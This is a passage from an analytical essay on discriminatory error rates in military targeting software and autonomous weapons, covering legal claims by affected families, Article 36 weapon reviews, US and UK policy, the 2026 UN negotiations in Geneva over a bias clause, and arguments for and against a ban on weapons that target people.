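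Only the third answer, that unequal error is a separate wrong, would give the families a claim when every strike complied with the other rules. The American legal scholar Peter Westen argued in the 1980s that equality is an "empty idea" because the underlying rights already determine how people must be treated. Vanessa Murphy, an ICRC legal adviser, replies in the discussion of Dvaladze's book that non-discrimination clauses prohibit some conduct that no other rule covers. Dvaladze accepts that humanitarian law is so detailed that such clauses are not often needed.

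The other rules might not cover how a force divides its efforts between groups. Suppose it can make only one improvement to X this year. It could halve group A's error rate, sparing 450 people, or cut group B's to 1%, sparing 300. The duty to minimise harm favours group A, although a civilian in group B would then be eight times as likely to be wrongly flagged as one in group A. If unequal error were a separate wrong, the force would have to justify making group B wait, and sparing 150 more people is a serious reason. The following year, halving group A's rate again would spare only 225 people, so the duty to minimise harm would also favour group B. Recognising a separate wrong would therefore change the decision in fewer cases than the size of the gap suggests.

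Proving a separate wrong would take the most work. The claimant would first have to persuade a court that the ban covers targeting, then satisfy Dvaladze's first three criteria. The force could then try to justify the gap. Human rights courts have accepted statistics as evidence for claims of this kind. In a 2007 case about Roma children in Czech special schools, the European Court of Human Rights treated statistics as enough to shift the burden of proof to the government.

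Software logs would be much better evidence than a list of casualties. If one wrong flag in 100 led to a strike, X would cause about nine mistaken strikes on group A and four on group B. Even if the error rates were equal, at least four of 13 such strikes would fall on group B by chance about 3% of the time. Group B might also suffer more strikes because drones watched it more closely, and no one could tell from a casualty list whether that or a higher error rate was the cause. The logs would show 400 wrong flags among 10,000 people in group B and 900 among 90,000 in group A, a difference in rates far too large to be chance. But the force holds the logs, and someone would still have to establish independently which flags were wrong.

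Choosing a remedy is also difficult. The software wrongly flagged 400 members of group B, but it would have wrongly flagged 100 of them even at group A's rate. The gap accounts for the other 300, and nobody can tell from the logs which 300 they were. Rishmawi lists restitution, compensation, rehabilitation and satisfaction (such as an official apology) as remedies that deserve more study in this field. Compensation for the whole community would fit this harm better than a separate award to each family. A court could also order the force to stop using X in group B's districts until it had corrected the error.

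## Duties to test for bias in weapon reviews, national policy and the Geneva talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to examine a weapon before adopting it, when the state can still change the software or restrict where its forces use it. Families who claim discrimination, by contrast, can act only after a strike. Article 36 does not mention bias, so it is debatable whether a lawyer may approve targeting software without knowing how often it misclassifies different groups of civilians.

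### What a weapon review has to establish

The duty begins when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether the protocol, or any other international law that binds it, would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state chooses its own procedure and need not publish the result, so outsiders seldom know what evidence its lawyers saw.

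The words "in some or all circumstances" matter most for unequal error. In the invented grazing district, the software wrongly flagged about 5% of civilians overall but 76% of herders with rifles. A lawyer who saw both figures could approve it for regions where few civilians carry rifles and rule it out in this one, while a lawyer who saw only the 5% might approve it everywhere. If ordinary civilians might match a weapon's target profile, a review without results by group is probably inadequate, because the reviewers cannot identify the circumstances in which using the weapon would be unlawful.

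A government could reply that Article 36 prescribes no test method, and that under the ICRC's commentary on the protocol, a review covers a weapon's normal, expected use rather than every possible misuse. That is a good answer for a missile that homes in on air defence radar, or if the civilians at risk arrived after the review, but a poor one if the state plans to use the weapon among herders, who are then part of the expected use.

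Timing is a practical difficulty because there may be no software to test at the study stage. The lawyers could approve further work on condition that testers measure each group's error rates, then review the weapon again before the state buys anything. A state that buys a finished product depends on what the seller will disclose.

States outside the protocol have no treaty duty to review weapons, and they disagree about whether customary law imposes one. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons discussed the subject at its last session, held in Geneva from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Ukraine called weapon review an emerging standard of international law and said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatically generated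 transcript. Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, objected to wording taken from Article 36. According to the transcript, Türkiye accepted the text on the final day on the understanding that each state would review weapons according to its own obligations.

### Software updates and decision support

A review of version one is weak evidence about version two if developers have retrained the model in between. Suppose a weapon wrongly flags 1% of 95,000 civilians in the majority and 1% of 5,000 in a minority, or 1,000 people in all. After an update, the rates are 0.7% and 4%. A reviewer who looked only at the total would see an improvement, because it falls to 865, but a civilian in the minority is four times as likely as before to be wrongly flagged.

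One dispute in Geneva was whether such an update needs a new review. It began with a December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), under which states should review any modification with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Britain preferred "material" to "significant", because it considered "material" more familiar to weapons lawyers. Russia wanted to delete the provision, arguing that legal review already covers the matter.

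According to the United Nations record of the debate, the United States proposed requiring review for a narrower set of modifications, those that could make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances or substantially change the circumstances in which a force could lawfully use it. The retrained weapon might meet that test, because a 4% error rate could make it unlawful to use in the minority's villages, but nobody would know without measuring the minority's error rate separately. The same applies to lowering the match threshold, which can greatly change error rates even if the model is unchanged.

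The Geneva draft covers only weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". This excludes decision support systems such as Lavender, whose suggestions reportedly need an officer's approval. The draft's paragraph on bias therefore does not apply to the systems that currently do most of the classifying of people.

Article 36 may apply more widely, because "means or method of warfare" is broader than "weapon". A government could argue that software for analysts is no more a means of warfare than a map is. This is plausible for a database that officers search among many other sources, but much less so where officers attack people mainly because the software flagged them, since the software is then a large part of how targets are chosen. States have not settled whether Article 36 covers such software. The commander's duty to verify targets applies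 even without a review.

### What national policies require

In the United States, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in weapons. Its January 2023 version requires realistic testing and a legal review, and many autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. If a system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must examine it again. On bias, the directive relies on the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI, under which the department will "take deliberate steps to minimize unintended bias in AI capabilities".

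Later decisions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth make extra testing by group less likely. In May 2025, Hegseth cut the Pentagon's independent weapons testing office to fewer than 50 people. His AI strategy of January 2026 called for much faster adoption and barred the department from using models with ideological "tuning". That restriction concerns the answers a model gives its users, and counting wrongly flagged herders involves no tuning. But an official who associates "bias" with political disputes may be slower to ask for the count.

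Britain's JSP 936, a Ministry of Defence directive from November 2024, applies to AI across defence, including decision support as well as weapons. It implements principles from 2022, one of which requires the people responsible for a system to "proactively mitigate the risk of unexpected or unintended biases or harms", both at rollout and when the system learns, changes or moves to a new use. This is firmer than the American wording.

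Neither principle specifies which error rate to measure, which groups to compare or the largest acceptable gap between them. A project team could take "deliberate steps", or mitigate a risk, without measuring the false-target rate for any group. The British principle at least gives a reviewer grounds to ask what the team did after each update.

### The bias paragraph in the UN draft

The December 2025 draft listed measures that states "should" take "in addition to their legal obligations". One was to "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, unintended bias", and the draft named data sets as one place where such bias can occur. A separate item covered automation bias. The text was provisional because the group did not treat any part as having consensus until the whole text did.

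The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots wanted these measures to become binding. In its March statement, *Box IV* (2026), the coalition asked the group to delete the phrase "in addition to their legal obligations". In September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to keep the references to preventing and mitigating bias.

Ukraine also wanted an obligation. It told the group that "should" ought to become "must" because mitigating bias is part of the precautions the law already requires. Peru wanted to replace "as much as possible" with "to the extent feasible", which is closer to the language of Article 57. Türkiye accepted the draft because "as much as possible" treats reducing bias as a continuing technical effort, not a guarantee.

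The United States objected that the paragraph had no link to humanitarian law. It wanted to drop "prevent" as a duplicate of "mitigate", and it considered "as much as possible" unwarranted while state practice was at such an early stage. Its own version covered bias in data sets, AI models and other components only where that bias may increase the risk that a weapon will "identify, select, and engage civilians or civilian objects".

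The American version usefully replaces a vague word with something close to a false-target rate, which testers can measure. But it leaves out civilians whom the software misses. If a weapon attacks a truck and fails to detect a wheelchair user beside it, the weapon has not selected or engaged that person. The wording also leaves out fighters who have surrendered, because they are not civilians. For automation bias, the United States proposed the broader phrase "risk of harm to civilians and civilian objects". Using that phrase in both paragraphs would have covered the missed civilians.

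To see how much the qualifiers matter, suppose testers find that a weapon wrongly flags 8% of herders and 1% of other civilians. A day spent changing the settings would reduce the herders' rate to 7%, a month of filming and retraining to 2%, and two years of work to 1%.

| Wording | Who favoured it | What it would ask of the force |
|---|---|---|
| "Should" mitigate, with no qualifier | United States, later Britain | Perhaps only the one-day change |
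| "Should", to the extent feasible | Peru | Probably the month's work, unless the need is urgent |
| "Should", as much as possible | Türkiye, among others | Arguably the two years' work |
| "Must", as much as possible | Ukraine | The same, as a legal duty |

A force that had never measured the herders' rate could not tell which of these steps it should take. The paragraph on testing, which called for realistic simulations, came closest to creating a duty to measure. Britain would have required simulations only "when necessary". Mexico argued that the possibility of algorithmic bias makes it necessary to test under conditions as unpredictable as real combat, and said it could accept an ICRC suggestion to add the word "representativeness". Adding it would help, but not enough for small groups. A representative sample of 2,000 civilians would include only 20 people from a group that makes up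 1% of the population, too few to measure a low error rate.

By 3 September, the chair's revised draft had replaced "as much as possible" with "as feasible". Britain thought the new wording was weaker, because "feasible" could refer to whether the measures themselves were feasible, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. Switzerland and Belgium shared the concern. Norway saw no need for the change, since "should" already made the paragraph an encouragement and "as much as possible" did not require the impossible. The United States then proposed removing the qualifier, and Britain agreed. The chair dropped "as feasible" but left the paragraph open for informal talks, because the United States still wanted a link to humanitarian law. Pakistan and Ireland were willing to consider one. Switzerland was more cautious, since a recommended measure might also serve purposes beyond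 legal compliance.

The group adopted its final report by consensus the next day, after informal talks. The version without a qualifier was the last one debated openly, so the adopted text may differ. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, records that Austria complained the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs were gone.

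The adopted text does not bind states. Türkiye stated for the record that the elements create no new obligations and should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data. A buyer can still make access to the data a condition of the contract, but the Geneva text does not oblige the seller to agree.

### What the Review Conference decided

The report went to the Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers prevented a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The expert group will instead draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will then decide whether it becomes a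 binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* suggests that a large majority agreed with them, but Jurist describes the same 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate.

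The two-year delay gives the drafters time to add a duty to measure false-target and missed-civilian rates for the groups at risk, even if they cannot agree on a maximum rate. If the instrument turns out to be voluntary, this duty would still give weapon reviewers and buyers a common list of figures to request.

### Whether bias is a reason to ban weapons that target people

Stop Killer Robots told the expert group that better testing is not enough and that the response to algorithmic bias must include a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing by the campaign group Article 36, had already cited growing concern about algorithmic bias when it argued for such a ban. In August 2026, an ICRC (2026) working paper recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military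 objectives by nature. The ICRC's blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) repeated the call for a ban on 3 December.

The argument from bias starts with the proxies in target profiles, which fit some civilians better than others. Testers can find a large gap in error rates between groups in a place they have studied, but people move, and the ICRC adds that a person's status and protection can change rapidly just before a strike. An autonomous weapon also has no officer to question each flag. A force therefore cannot confidently predict whom the weapon will misclassify. Owuamanam (2026), in *The machines must not choose who dies*, adds that automated force will fall hardest on the people least able to build or resist it.

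A ban would protect every group from being wrongly selected by such weapons, without anyone first having to measure whether error rates differ between groups. The ICRC's other restriction would remove another source of unequal error, because software would no longer have to judge from people's movements whether a house was being used as a command post.

Governments can accept that software can be biased and still prefer testing and limits to a ban. Russia argues that existing law fully covers these weapons and that the weapons could reduce harm. A force can also confine an anti-personnel weapon to a stretch of front line that civilians have left, where differences between groups of civilians hardly matter. The December draft included such limits on area, duration and types of target. If a weapon wrongly flagged fewer people in every group than soldiers did, a ban would leave all of those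 groups worse off.

This reply is strongest for a battlefield without civilians, but even there it does not cover wounded and surrendering fighters, whom the law also protects. They are most common at the front, and software may recognise surrender better in one army than in another. The comparison with soldiers is still hypothetical because no public test has made it.

Supporters of a ban often cite landmines. As the ICRC recounts, states first restricted anti-personnel mines and later banned them completely because of their indiscriminate effects. This shows that states can ban a weapon that selects its own victims, but it gives little support to a ban based on bias. A mine explodes under almost anyone who steps on it, civilian or soldier, so its error rate is nearly the same for every group.

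A ban would also leave much of the problem in place, because officers could still use decision support systems to choose people, and weapons aimed at objects could still fail to detect civilians nearby. The Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia was apparently seeking propane tanks. A ban on targeting people might therefore not have covered it, but the ICRC's restriction of targets to military objectives by nature would have.

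If future tests showed low and nearly equal error rates in every population, the argument from bias would be much weaker, and the case for a ban would have to rest on other grounds. The ICRC gave such grounds in an earlier statement, when it based its recommendation on ethical considerations and on the need to protect civilians and fighters who are out of action. Bias therefore works better as a supporting argument for a ban than as the main one. The case for relying on tests has a more immediate weakness, because neither the American and British principles nor any of the wordings in the table would require a military force to measure its errors by group.
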